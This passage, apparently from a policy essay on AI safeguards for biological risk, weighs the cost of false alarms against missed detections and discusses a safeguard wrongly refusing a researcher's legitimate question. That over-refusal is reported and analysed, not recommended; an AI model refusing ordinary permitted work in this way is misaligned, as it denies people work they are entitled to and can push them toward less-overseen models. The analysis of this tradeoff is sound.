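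This was one question with one judge, and the safeguard's mistake in refusing it doesn't prove that the threshold was too low. But it shows how a false alarm can do more than inconvenience researchers. If strict safeguards drive them to models with fewer safeguards, the developer can see less of how people use AI for biology, and anyone with bad intentions can make the same switch.

That consideration reduces the benefit of safeguards on one company's model, but it doesn't make a missed crossing harmless, particularly when the model can do things that no freely available one can. The case for accepting more false alarms is strong for biological weapons, where a miss could kill many people, and weaker for abilities whose misuse would do limited and reversible damage. The harm from a false alarm, F, also depends on the safeguard. It is much smaller for a safeguard that blocks a narrow set of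 requests and lets ordinary biology through than for one that refuses whole subjects, so a developer with a narrow safeguard can justify switching it on at a lower score.
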